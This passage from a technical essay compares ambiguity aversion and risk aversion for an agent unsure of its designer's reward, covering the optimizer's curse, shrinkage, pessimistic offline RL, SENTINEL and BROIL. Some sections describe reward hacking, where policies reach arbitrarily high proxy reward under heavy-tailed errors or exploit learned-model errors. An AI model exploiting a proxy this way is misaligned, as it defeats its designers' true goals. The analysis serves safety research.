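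Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) note in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the order makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility. It does matter to an ambiguity-averse agent. With φ = √, Rob values an ex post toss between Unclear and Mirror at 5 and an ex ante toss at 2.5.

Saito gives the ex post value a weight of δ and the ex ante value a weight of 1 − δ, where δ is the person's belief that the toss removes the uncertainty. A maxmin Rob then values the toss at 5δ and prefers it to Sure only if δ is above 0.8. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, instead model nature as picking a scenario (a set of probability distributions) before the person moves and one distribution from that set afterwards. The toss removes all of the ambiguity if each scenario contains a single distribution, because the distribution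 is then fixed before the person moves, and it removes none if there is only one scenario and it contains every distribution.

A designer's preferences usually seem to be settled before the agent randomises. Rob's toss cannot change whether Alice likes grass, just as it cannot change the contents of a sealed urn. It is then natural to average over the toss separately for each hypothesis, as in V_θ(π) when π is a randomised policy. But Alice may have no view about an object she has never thought about until she sees what Rob has done with it, and she may form that view perhaps partly because of what he did. In that case the toss comes before her preference, and a maxmin agent has reason to expect no protection from randomising.

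Rob also needs to follow through if the coin picks Unclear, even though he then values Unclear at 0 and Sure at 4. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that an ambiguity-averse person in this position will want to toss again, and may never stop. Bade has proposed the condition that such agents should not revise their beliefs after a signal unrelated to the environment, such as an independent coin toss. *Ambiguous Contracts* describes this condition as one way to formalise the case against Raiffa. Rob's beliefs about A and B should be the same after the toss, so he finds Unclear as unattractive as before.

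Experiments suggest that people have no settled view of these tosses. Kuzmics and colleagues offered some subjects the coin as an explicit option, and a third party tossed it after the balls had been drawn from the urns. Of the subjects who saw only the standard instructions, 26% chose the coin. The share was 67% among those who also watched a video that went through the toss ball by ball, as Raiffa did, 41% among those whose video went through it one coin face at a time, and 55% among those who watched both. The videos added no information about the payoffs. Each group had only 44 to 56 members, but the differences would be hard to explain if people had fully understood the bets from the start.

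After both videos, the share betting on white rose from 45% to 58% among subjects who had no coin option, but fell from 37% to 23% among those who could choose the coin. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that people find ambiguity aversion reasonable on reflection, since subjects moved towards white when that was consistent with the ambiguity models and away from it when it wasn't. The difference between the two groups after both videos was highly significant, but the experimenters had not planned that comparison.

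The order of events seems to matter less to people than it does in theory. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, had more than 400 subjects choose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with two chips of unknown colours. The unknown bag paid slightly more. When subjects made a single choice, about half took the known bag, giving up money to avoid the ambiguity. In the other treatments, subjects chose a bag for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted. Only 25 to 29% took the known bag for both, apparently because many subjects treated the die as a hedge. Rolling the die before or after the draw made no difference. In a follow-up, subjects still hedged even when the experimenters filled the unknown bag after rolling the die, which should have made the hedge useless according to both Saito and Ke and Zhang.

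For Rob, his designer can choose the order of the minimum and the average when she writes his objective.

### When the attitudes agree

If Rob's choice of policy fully determines the trajectory, his return under each hypothesis is V_θ(π), so applying u to the return is the same as applying it to V_θ(π). A risk-averse agent and an ambiguity-averse agent with φ = u therefore rank policies the same way. In the table, the rows for u = √ and φ = √ agree on Sure, Unclear and Mirror and differ only on Coin. An experiment in which every action has a certain result cannot show which attitude an agent has unless the agent's policies randomise.

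This weakens one of the arguments for treating ignorance separately from chance. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis recommend their approach for applications such as autonomous driving because they consider these systems nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to a lack of information. But if driving is nearly deterministic, their two objectives nearly coincide, and applying a utility function to the return would produce almost the same behaviour. The distinction matters most when chance and ignorance both contribute a lot of uncertainty.

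*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* appears to give a more general case of agreement. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) study an agent that maximises a percentile, the level of reward that its policy will reach with, say, 90% probability. The agent knows only that the true distribution of rewards is close to a reference distribution, so it plans for the worst distribution nearby. For bell-shaped reference distributions and a suitable measure of distance, they prove that this agent acts exactly like a more risk-averse agent that trusts the reference distribution but uses a stricter percentile.

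However, the risk in Ruan and colleagues' model differs from the risk in Coin. They multiply each uncertain reward by the discounted time the policy is expected to spend earning it, which averages out chance in the world before they compute the percentile. Coin would carry no risk by this measure, because its average reward is 5 under every hypothesis. They show that distrusting a posterior over rewards can be equivalent to trusting it and being more cautious about its bad cases, but this doesn't imply that an agent that avoids Unclear will also avoid Coin.

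### Is a precise posterior ambiguity at all?

Unlike someone betting on Ellsberg's urn, who isn't told the odds, Rob has a posterior that assigns A a probability of exactly one half. One could therefore argue that he faces no ambiguity, only a second layer of risk on top of the coin tosses and blocked tunnels.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) define ambiguity as missing information about payoffs or probabilities, which an agent represents by a set of prior distributions. They illustrate this with two pairs of boxes of coloured marbles. In the first pair, the left box always pays zero, while the right box pays zero only on average. In the second, the value of the blue marbles in the right box is unknown. An ambiguity-averse, risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the first two boxes but chooses the left box in the second pair. With a single prior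 over the blue marbles' payoffs, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent in both pairs, and a risk-averse agent chooses the left box in both. They conclude that a single prior cannot explain ambiguity aversion.

That conclusion holds for agents that merge the two layers. The smooth model keeps them separate and reproduces the ambiguity-averse choices with a single prior. With a linear u and a concave φ, the agent is indifferent to the risk in the first pair but values the unknown box less in the second, because that box's average payoff differs across hypotheses.

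Ambiguity in this model is a second layer of risk, because φ only measures how much more cautious the agent is about which hypothesis is right than about chance. Klibanoff and colleagues justify the extra caution by the quality of the information. Someone may guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, yet trust that number much less than the 20% printed on a lottery ticket.

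Under their definition, neutrality means treating both layers alike, so an agent that dislikes chance but has no aversion to uncertainty about its reward oddly counts as ambiguity-loving. With u = √, such an agent needs φ(x) = x² to undo the square root, and it then values Coin at 2.5 but Unclear at 5.

Segal (1987) took the opposite view, that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are "two sides of the same coin". If so, people who avoid unknown odds should equally avoid two-stage gambles with known odds. Halevy's subjects largely did, but *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) found that this depends on who takes part. The study tested 84 actuaries at a professional congress and 125 university students. One deck of cards could have either of two compositions with equal, stated probabilities, and another could have the same two compositions with unknown probabilities.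 Both groups were ambiguity-averse, but the strong link between attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage risk did not hold among the actuaries. The paper concluded that the main cause of ambiguity aversion in both groups was a specific response to unknown probabilities.

Rob's posterior falls between these two decks. It is a definite number, but it depends on assumptions nobody has verified. In the toy calculation with Alice's dirt and grass routes, the posterior probability that grass is bad was 0.88, given even prior odds and β = 2. If Alice is less careful and β is 1, it is 0.73. If β is 5, it is 0.99. An agent that doesn't know β has a range of posteriors, and picking one hides some of its ignorance.

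### A set of reweighted posteriors

An agent can keep the whole range. Let C be a set of distributions over the reward hypotheses, each a reweighted version of the posterior, and score a policy by

min over μ′ in C of Σ_θ μ′(θ) · V_θ(π)

This is maxmin expected utility with reward hypotheses in place of the compositions of an urn. If C contains only μ, the agent maximises the average return. If C contains every distribution over the hypotheses with positive probability under μ, the formula gives the lowest V_θ(π), as in the maxmin row of the table. If C contains every distribution that gives each hypothesis at most 1/α times its posterior probability, the formula gives CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of the posterior.

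The intermediate cases matter because the lowest V_θ(π) barely depends on the posterior. If A had a probability of 99%, Unclear would have an average return of 9.9, but the maxmin agent would still value it at 0. If C instead allows A any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, Unclear and Mirror are each worth 3, Sure is worth 4 and Coin is worth 5. A toss between Unclear and Mirror is also worth 5, because its value doesn't depend on the probability of A. If the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, Unclear is worth 4.5, which is more than Sure. A risk-averse agent can use the same set by averaging E[u(return) | θ] instead of V_θ(π).

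The shape of C determines which policies lose most. Ruan and colleagues let C contain all the reward distributions within a certain distance of the reference. They prove that the worst-case average is the ordinary average minus a penalty, which is that distance times a measure of how much time the policy spends in each state and action. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is largest for a policy that spends all its time in one state and action, because it relies on a single uncertain reward.

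Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that learning makes the distributions in such a set more alike, until taking the minimum has no effect. This happens for grass, because Alice's choice of proxy is evidence about it. Her proxy carries no information about lava, so if Rob starts with prior probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 that lava is good, he finishes with the same range, whatever value of β he assumes.

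## Is pessimism about a proxy reward just good Bayesian inference?

Some caution that looks like ambiguity aversion is just correct inference. Suppose an agent uses a proxy reward to estimate how good each policy is, then chooses the policy with the highest estimate. That policy tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the proxy overrates policies no more often than it underrates them. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed how to correct for it. An agent that applies their correction rates uncertain options lower without being averse to uncertainty, so it may seem to need no further pessimism.

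### Why the best estimate disappoints

Suppose option i has a true value t_i and the agent has an unbiased estimate of it, x_i, whose errors average zero. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. Then x_k ≥ x_m and t_k ≤ t_m, so

x_k − t_k ≥ x_m − t_m

The true values alone determine which option is m, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The error in the estimate of the chosen option, k, must therefore average at least zero, and it averages more than zero whenever the agent might choose wrongly.

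To see how large the effect is, suppose all n options have a true value of zero and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is then the average of the largest of n normal draws. Write f for the normal density and F(x) for the probability that one draw falls below x. The largest draw falls below x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, so its density is n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating by parts gives an average of

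n(n − 1) · ∫ f(x)² · F(x)ⁿ⁻² dx

For two options this is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For three it is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, because F averages one half when weighted by the symmetric function f². For ten options, numerical integration gives 1.54. These match the values from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If the errors are normal, the expected disappointment grows slowly and is still below 5 for a million options.

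Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If every route Rob can take crosses the same misjudged bridge, the mistake raises or lowers all his estimates by the same amount and does not affect which route he picks.

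*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same problem, stresses that the curse makes the agent expect too much from the option it picks, but doesn't necessarily make that option the wrong choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent has no other information about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Picking it can be a mistake if some estimates are noisier than others, or if the agent could take something of known value instead.

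### Shrinking each estimate towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior using Bayes' rule. If true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate x has normal noise with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

x / (1 + σ²)

An estimate of 3 with noise of 2 shrinks to 3/5 = 0.6. An estimate of 1.5 with noise of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, so the second option's estimate is now twice the first's, although it started at half.

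Using the posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, because it is the average true value given the estimates, so choosing an option using those estimates introduces no further bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that the agent also makes better choices on average, since it picks the option with the highest average true value given everything it has observed.

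Unlike a penalty for uncertainty, the correction can raise an option's value as well as lower it. The next table compares it with smooth ambiguity aversion, using the exponential φ from earlier with α = 3. For a normal posterior, that φ subtracts α/2 times the posterior variance. The variance is 0.8 for the noisy options and 0.2 for the others.

| Estimate | Noise | Value to a neutral agent | Value to an ambiguity-averse agent |
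|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

If both options look bad, the neutral agent prefers the noisier one, because its low estimate is more likely to be a mistake. The ambiguity-averse agent prefers the option with the more precise estimate whether both look good or both look bad. An experimenter who tested only options that looked good could not tell the two agents apart.

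The remedy requires a prior and an estimate of the noise. Ben-Haim objects by asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" (the probability densities). An organisation that evaluates many similar options can estimate them from its own records. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions. A designer who has written one proxy for one robot has no such records.

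### When the errors have heavy tails

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose the prior is normal, as before, but the noise follows a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which has a very heavy tail. The posterior means are then as follows.

| Estimate | Posterior mean, normal noise | Posterior mean, Cauchy noise |
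|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

Under normal noise, a higher estimate always means a better option. But if the noise is Cauchy, a neutral agent prefers an option with an estimate of 3 to one with an estimate of 10, because it attributes the 10 almost entirely to error. The agent therefore distrusts extreme proxy scores without being averse to uncertainty. If its prior over true values also had a heavy tail, though, an estimate of 10 might well reflect a very good option.

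Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually do not make this inference. They often subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model's output distribution departs from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this works if the reward's errors have a light tail, because the best policies can then reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty is weakened. If the tail is heavy, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

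A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a policy shifts a small probability ε onto outputs whose error exceeds t, and the original model produces such outputs with probability q. The policy's average reward rises by at least about ε · t, and its KL divergence from the original model is about ε · ln(ε/q). Let t be a million and ε one in a thousand, so that the policy behaves like the original model 99.9% of the time and the reward rises by at least about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.035 if the tail is heavy, with q = 1/t³, but about 1,000 if q = e⁻ᵗ.

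Kwa and colleagues searched for the tails of some reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring about those models. But they warn that later sources of reward may have heavy tails, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. A Bayesian agent would avoid the problem if its model of the errors included the heavy tail. If it assumed normal noise, it would treat a score of a million as evidence of a very good output.

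### A pessimistic belief or a pessimistic attitude?

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior mean, and when the proxy carries no information, as with lava, it moves the estimate all the way there but no further. If Rob's prior for the value of lava is symmetric about zero, his corrected estimate is zero, and a neutral Rob still drives through the lava.

Rob will avoid something unfamiliar if he believes that unfamiliar things are usually bad, or if he dislikes not knowing. The four options from earlier separate these two reasons. If Rob is neutral, he rejects Unclear, which gives 10 under hypothesis A and 0 under B, for a sure 4 only if he thinks A has a probability below 0.4. But then B has a probability above 0.6, so Mirror, which gives 0 under A and 10 under B, is worth more than 6 to him. No probabilities for A and B would make him reject both Unclear and Mirror for the sure 4,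 for the same reason that no probability of drawing red can explain Ellsberg's two-colour choices.

A third hypothesis, C, can explain it. Under C, anything Rob's designer has never considered is worth nothing. Suppose Rob gives C a probability of 0.3 and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Sure and Coin have the same average returns as before.

| Option | Neutral, A and B only | Neutral, with C at 0.3 | Maxmin, A and B only |
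|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mirror | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Toss between Unclear and Mirror | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The pessimistic belief and the pessimistic attitude both lead Rob to prefer Sure to both Unclear and Mirror. They differ on the toss, which is worth 5 to the maxmin agent if the reward is already settled. A neutral agent that believes in C gains nothing by tossing, because both objects are worthless under C.

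They also differ in whether Alice's answers could prove them wrong. C is a claim about what she wants, so Rob should abandon it if she turns out to like one new object after another. The maxmin rule makes no claim about Alice, so her answers cannot prove it wrong, though they may leave it with no uncertainty to act on.

### Writing the pessimism into the prior

Stuart Armstrong thinks that beliefs like C can provide most of what people want from pessimism. His post *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) defines the true reward as the proxy plus an error. If each possible error is as likely as its negative, the errors cancel and the agent maximises the proxy. But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe that maximising the proxy gives a worse result than some default policy would.

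In Armstrong's example, a factory owner wants nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. If the error had the opposite sign, the owner would value twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Ruling out such owners breaks the symmetry between the error and its negative, so the agent no longer maximises the proxy.

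For Rob, the direct route beats the detour by 4 + 2w, where w is the true value of a lava cell. Suppose Alice tells him only that the route her proxy ranks highest is worse than the detour. Then 4 + 2w is negative, so w is below −2. This rules out +10 and leaves −10, so a neutral Rob takes the detour.

A reader of the post objected that one such fact doesn't rule out much, because the agent can find a different policy with a high proxy score. If Rob could also cut across a swamp, and the value of swamp were unrelated to the value of lava, Alice's hint would not stop him from driving through the swamp.

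In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong tried adding more of the designer's knowledge. An agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that 100 of the others also matter to them, but not which 100. If it maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 that matter, it spends something on the unknown ones but almost nothing on "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much of the budget to raise. In the last version, the outcome is only as good as the lowest of the 105 variables. Once 40 variables are stiff, the agent is almost certain that at least one of them matters, so it raises all 1,005.

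That agent behaves cautiously, but it still maximises an average. The minimum is part of each hypothesis about what people want, whereas a maxmin agent takes the minimum across hypotheses. Armstrong generalises the point in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Anyone who recommends taking the minimum over several utility functions should have a reason to expect it to work. If they do, they can include that reason in a Bayesian mixture, which also lets the agent weigh caution against other gains.

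Abram Demski is less confident in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that a weighted average of imperfect reward functions is another imperfect reward function, and asks why it should be safe to optimise. Suppose every hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a probability of 0.4. An outcome worth 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, while an outcome worth 1 under the true hypothesis and 0 under the others averages 0.4. The agent therefore prefers the outcome that is worthless under the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent won't make this choice.

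Armstrong answered in the comments that this holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If that reward falls steeply once people lose any one thing they value, an agent that accounts for this will probably limit the loss. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed, but he was reluctant to make one about resources.

Demski's other objection is that the guarantees of Bayesian inference generally require realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Armstrong accepted this and proposed making the set of hypotheses very large. Demski doubted that people have an exact utility function for the set to contain. His objection does not by itself support maxmin, because maxmin uses the same set of hypotheses.

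### A guarantee instead of a prior

Offline reinforcement learning has a different argument for pessimism. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards and cannot experiment. It uses the data to calculate an interval for each option, x_i ± b_i, such that with high probability (say 95%) all the intervals contain their options' true values. It then chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound, x_i − b_i.

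Call the chosen option k and the truly best option m. If the intervals hold,

t_k ≥ x_k − b_k ≥ x_m − b_m ≥ t_m − 2b_m

The first and last steps use the intervals, and the middle step holds because k has the highest lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2b_m compared with the best option, however little it knows about the others. If it chose the option with the highest estimate instead, the same reasoning would limit the loss only to b_m + b_k. This limit is weak because an option with little data and a lucky estimate has a large b_k and is likely to have the highest estimate. This is the optimizer's curse again, and choosing by the lower bound controls it without a prior over true values.

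In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), Jin, Yang and Wang extended the argument to decisions over many steps. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated value at each step. How far the resulting policy falls short of the best one depends on how uncertain the estimates are for the states and actions the best policy would visit, so the data need not cover every policy well.

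The lower bound is too low on average, whereas the shrinkage estimate is meant to be right on average. The agent accepts this inaccuracy to limit how badly it can do. With intervals of two standard deviations, the estimates of 3 and 1.5 from the table become −1 and 0.5, so the ranking reverses, as it did under shrinkage.

Ben-Haim describes another method that needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate can be off by the most units of its own noise before the value falls below that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the estimate of 3 can be off by 1.25 units and the estimate of 1.5 by 2 units, so the agent chooses the option estimated at 1.5. A more demanding agent, with a minimum above 1, may gamble on the noisier option instead, because the precise one has little room for error left.

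A confidence interval requires observations of the thing it bounds. In the usual offline problem, the recorded rewards are observations of the true reward. But no number of proxy readings can establish how far the proxy is from what Alice wants, so we have to assume a limit on that distance. Given such a limit, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for stopping optimisation early that provably avoids the point where improving the proxy score starts to lower the true return. It also derives a training method that maximises the worst-case reward.

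Suppose Rob assumes only that each lava cell is worth between −10 and +10. The direct route is then worth 4 ± 20 relative to the detour. Its lower bound is −16, so he takes the detour. If each lava cell is in fact worth +10, he loses 24. This is within the guarantee of 2 · 20 = 40, but a guarantee that loose is not very reassuring.

### Does extra pessimism insure against a wrong prior?

According to *AISC team report* (2023), by a group that studied alternatives to full optimisation, maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. Defenders of pessimism can accept this but argue that Rob's beliefs may not be well calibrated, so he should be more cautious than his prior implies.

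In the lava example, if unfamiliar terrain is bad with probability q, the direct route scores 24 − 40q points more than the detour on average. Rob's prior puts q at 0.5. If that is right, always taking the detour scores 4 points lower per trip. If q is really 0.8, the detour scores 8 points higher, and if q is really 0.2, it scores 16 points lower. If these two errors are equally likely, the detour still scores 4 points lower on average, the same as when the prior is right, so doubt about the prior doesn't change the average loss from caution.

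The detour does better on average only if Rob's prior tends to be too optimistic. If Alice has reason to think it does, she can raise q, as Armstrong recommends. Otherwise, her case for the detour rests on an attitude rather than a belief, namely that she minds losing 16 more than she would value gaining 24.

Selection provides a better argument for extra pessimism, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value has been overestimated. Suppose ten options have true values drawn from the N(0, 1) prior, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 2, but the agent thinks it is only 0.5. The highest estimate averages 3.4. The agent shrinks it to about 2.8, although the option is really worth 0.7 on average. If a safe option is worth 1, the agent passes it up and loses 0.3 on average, which enough extra pessimism would have prevented.

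The opposite mistake loses about as much value, however. If the noise is really 0.5 and the agent thinks it is 2, the highest estimate averages 1.7 and the agent shrinks it to 0.3, so it takes the safe option and misses one worth 1.4. An agent can avoid much of either mistake by inferring the noise from the spread of the ten estimates, which would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 if the noise were 2 and 1.1 if it were 0.5. A hierarchical prior does this by treating the noise and the spread of true values as unknowns.

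Inference cannot add a hypothesis that nobody included. If every hypothesis Rob has values lava at zero, neither his posterior nor the worst case over his hypotheses treats lava as bad, so a maxmin Rob drives through it too. A penalty based on how much data he has would still apply, because he has none on lava. But without data, the size of the penalty depends on the range of values he assumes. If the detour takes 30 extra steps and he assumes that lava loses him at most 10 points per cell, the lower bound for the direct route is 10 points above the detour, so he will drive into the lava even if it destroys him.

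## How do algorithms separate ignorance from chance?

An algorithm can treat ignorance and chance differently only if it handles them in separate steps. The gambles it avoids depend on where the calculation gives extra weight to bad cases. An agent can apply CVaR (conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of cases) to the returns that chance produces under each hypothesis, to the average returns V_θ(π) of the different hypotheses, to both in sequence, or to all possible returns pooled together.

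The next table uses α = ½, so each CVaR is the average of the worst half. R_θ is the return if hypothesis θ is true, and R is the return when both θ and the chance outcome are unknown. The new option, Mixed, involves both kinds of uncertainty. It pays 10 or 6 if A is true and 4 or 0 if B is true, with the two payoffs equally likely in each case.

| Where the pessimism sits | Objective | Coin | Unclear | Mixed |
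|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | average of R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| On the returns within each hypothesis | average over θ of CVaR(R_θ) | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| On each hypothesis's average | CVaR over θ of V_θ(π) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| On both in sequence | CVaR over θ of CVaR(R_θ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the pooled returns | CVaR(R) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Sure is worth 4 in every row. An agent that is pessimistic only within each hypothesis rejects Coin and accepts Unclear, the opposite of what an ambiguity-averse agent does.

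No utility function can produce that pattern. Averaging u(R_θ) within each hypothesis and then over the posterior gives the same number as averaging u(R) over the pooled returns. CVaR is not the average of any function of the return, so pooling changes the result.

Applying CVaR once to the pooled returns can be more cautious than applying it twice. Suppose an option always returns 6 under A, while under B it returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The worst half of the returns under B also averages 6, so the sequential rule values the option at 6. The worst half of the pooled returns includes every −10 and averages 4.4.

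### Penalties on variance and exponential utility

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give each kind of variance its own weight. Their agent does not know the dynamics of its environment, so a hypothesis is one setting of the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state. The network also takes a random input, which represents chance. Restated for rewards instead of costs, their objective is

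average return − Σ_t √( b² · B_t + c² · W_t )

where B_t is the variance between hypotheses of the average reward at step t, and W_t is the average variance of that reward within a hypothesis. For the one-step options, Coin is worth 5 − 5c and Unclear is worth 5 − 5b. A designer can therefore make the agent avoid either one and accept the other.

However, variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. An object worth 4 under A and 104 under B is never worse than Sure, yet its average is 54 and its standard deviation is 50, so an agent with b above 1 still prefers Sure. CVaR can't produce this mistake, because raising a return in one case never lowers the average of the worst cases.

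Depeweg and colleagues add up the penalties step by step because low risk at every step implies low risk overall, though the reverse doesn't hold. But this sum doesn't account for hedging across steps. If Rob spends one step on Unclear and the next on Mirror, he earns a total of 5 for certain. The reward at each step is still uncertain by 2.5, so the penalties add up to 5b, the same as if he had spent both steps on Unclear.

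Depeweg and colleagues tested the objective on two simulators, using a fixed batch of data each time. On a benchmark that imitates industrial control, the policy trained without any penalty did badly on the true system because it had exploited errors in the learned model. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between cost and model error. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies also had a large penalty on chance, perhaps because turbulence does most harm in the noisiest states. They found no single ratio of b to c that suited both tasks.

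The exponential utility that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply to each hypothesis's average gives a policy the certainty equivalent

−(1/k) · ln Σ_θ μ(θ) · exp(−k · V_θ(π))

where k is the strength of the aversion. (The same number is a worst case over posteriors in which each departure from μ costs its KL divergence.) With k = 0.5, Coin is worth 5 and Unclear 1.37.

Their policy-gradient algorithm improves a policy through many small changes to its parameters. It multiplies each hypothesis's influence on the next change by exp(−k · V_θ(π)), so training concentrates on the hypotheses under which the current policy does badly. For example, when the policy picks Unclear and k = 0.5, hypothesis B gets 99.3% of the influence.

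The experiments provide little evidence about whether this helps. In a small grid world, the averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with k = 0.001 was overly cautious, while those with k = 0.01 and k = 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. A higher k means more aversion and should not make an agent less cautious, so noise in training probably mattered more than k.

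### CVaR in sequence and CVaR on the pool

*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) builds the sequential rule in the table, called "composite risk", into a learning algorithm. An ensemble of four networks learned a histogram of possible returns for every action. Each network was trained on a random subset of the data, a third of it on average. The spread within a histogram represents chance, and differences between the networks' histograms represent ignorance. For each action, the algorithm computes CVaR within each network, then computes CVaR across the four results. It picks the action with the highest final value.

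In a simulated highway with ten other vehicles, this agent averaged 341 crashes per run over 20 runs. The same ensemble averaged 617 crashes when it maximised average return and 646 when it used CVaR only within each network. Pessimism about chance alone therefore did not reduce crashes here, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the second step. Eriksson and colleagues did not include an agent that used only the second step in this comparison, so we cannot tell from these results whether the first is needed. The safest agent also earned the highest average return, because the reward function already penalises unsafe driving.

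They also used random mixtures of 100 bell curves to check how well the sequential rule approximates CVaR on the pool. It came closer than the rule that is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. But the sequential rule and CVaR on the pool remain different objectives, as Mixed and the option with the rare −10 show.

One method in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) treats the agent's changing beliefs as part of the state and optimises the CVaR of the return, so a single operation covers both ignorance and chance. Rigter also applies risk-sensitive optimisation to offline learning, where the agent builds a model of the environment from recorded data and plans inside it. An ordinary planner tends to favour parts of the model that the data do not cover, where the model can predict returns that the real environment would not produce. Plausible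 models disagree most in those parts, so returns pooled across models are more spread out there, and a risk-averse planner tends to avoid them.

The pool avoids the need to estimate ignorance and chance separately, but it treats Coin and Unclear alike. Rigter notes that methods averse to ignorance and neutral to chance suit a policy that will run many times, since luck averages out over the runs. For a single run, there is more reason to care about both.

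### What changes when the reward is unknown

All of these methods except the general formulas were designed mainly for unknown dynamics. Some of the work is easier when only the reward is unknown, because the agent can score one set of trajectories under every reward hypothesis. With unknown dynamics, it has to simulate the policy separately under each hypothesis.

Learning is harder when an agent is unsure what its designer wants. The agent can find out how the world works by acting in it, but it sees only the proxy reward, so acting may teach it nothing about the true one.

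The networks in an ensemble can also agree while the true reward is still uncertain. Suppose the proxy gives Unclear a reward of 10, and Rob trains four networks on that proxy as in *SENTINEL*. With enough experience, all four predict 10 and the ensemble shows almost no ignorance, although B may still be true. To represent doubt about the reward, the agent must either train each network on a different reward hypothesis or keep a posterior over the hypotheses in some other way.

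### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from such a posterior. Imitation learning trains an agent from demonstrations, which usually fit many reward functions. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · Σ_θ μ(θ) · V_θ(π) + (1 − λ) · CVaR over θ of V_θ(π)

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the agent maximises the average return under its posterior, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction of hypotheses. This rule is close to the one Ellsberg proposed in 1961, with λ as the confidence in the best estimate, but it uses CVaR instead of the minimum.

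With α = ½, Unclear is worth 5λ and Coin is worth 5 for any λ. The agent prefers Unclear to Sure only if λ is above 0.8. BROIL ignores risk from chance because it averages over chance first.

CVaR can be written as a worst case over reweighted posteriors, in which an adversary chooses a new probability for each hypothesis, capped at 1/α times its posterior probability. The adversary gives the worst hypothesis as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, until the probabilities sum to one. With α = ¾, the cap on each of Rob's hypotheses is ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. For Unclear, the adversary gives B a probability of ⅔ and A the remaining ⅓, so the value is 3.33. Averaging the worst three quarters of cases directly gives the same number.

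For computation, a third form is more useful:

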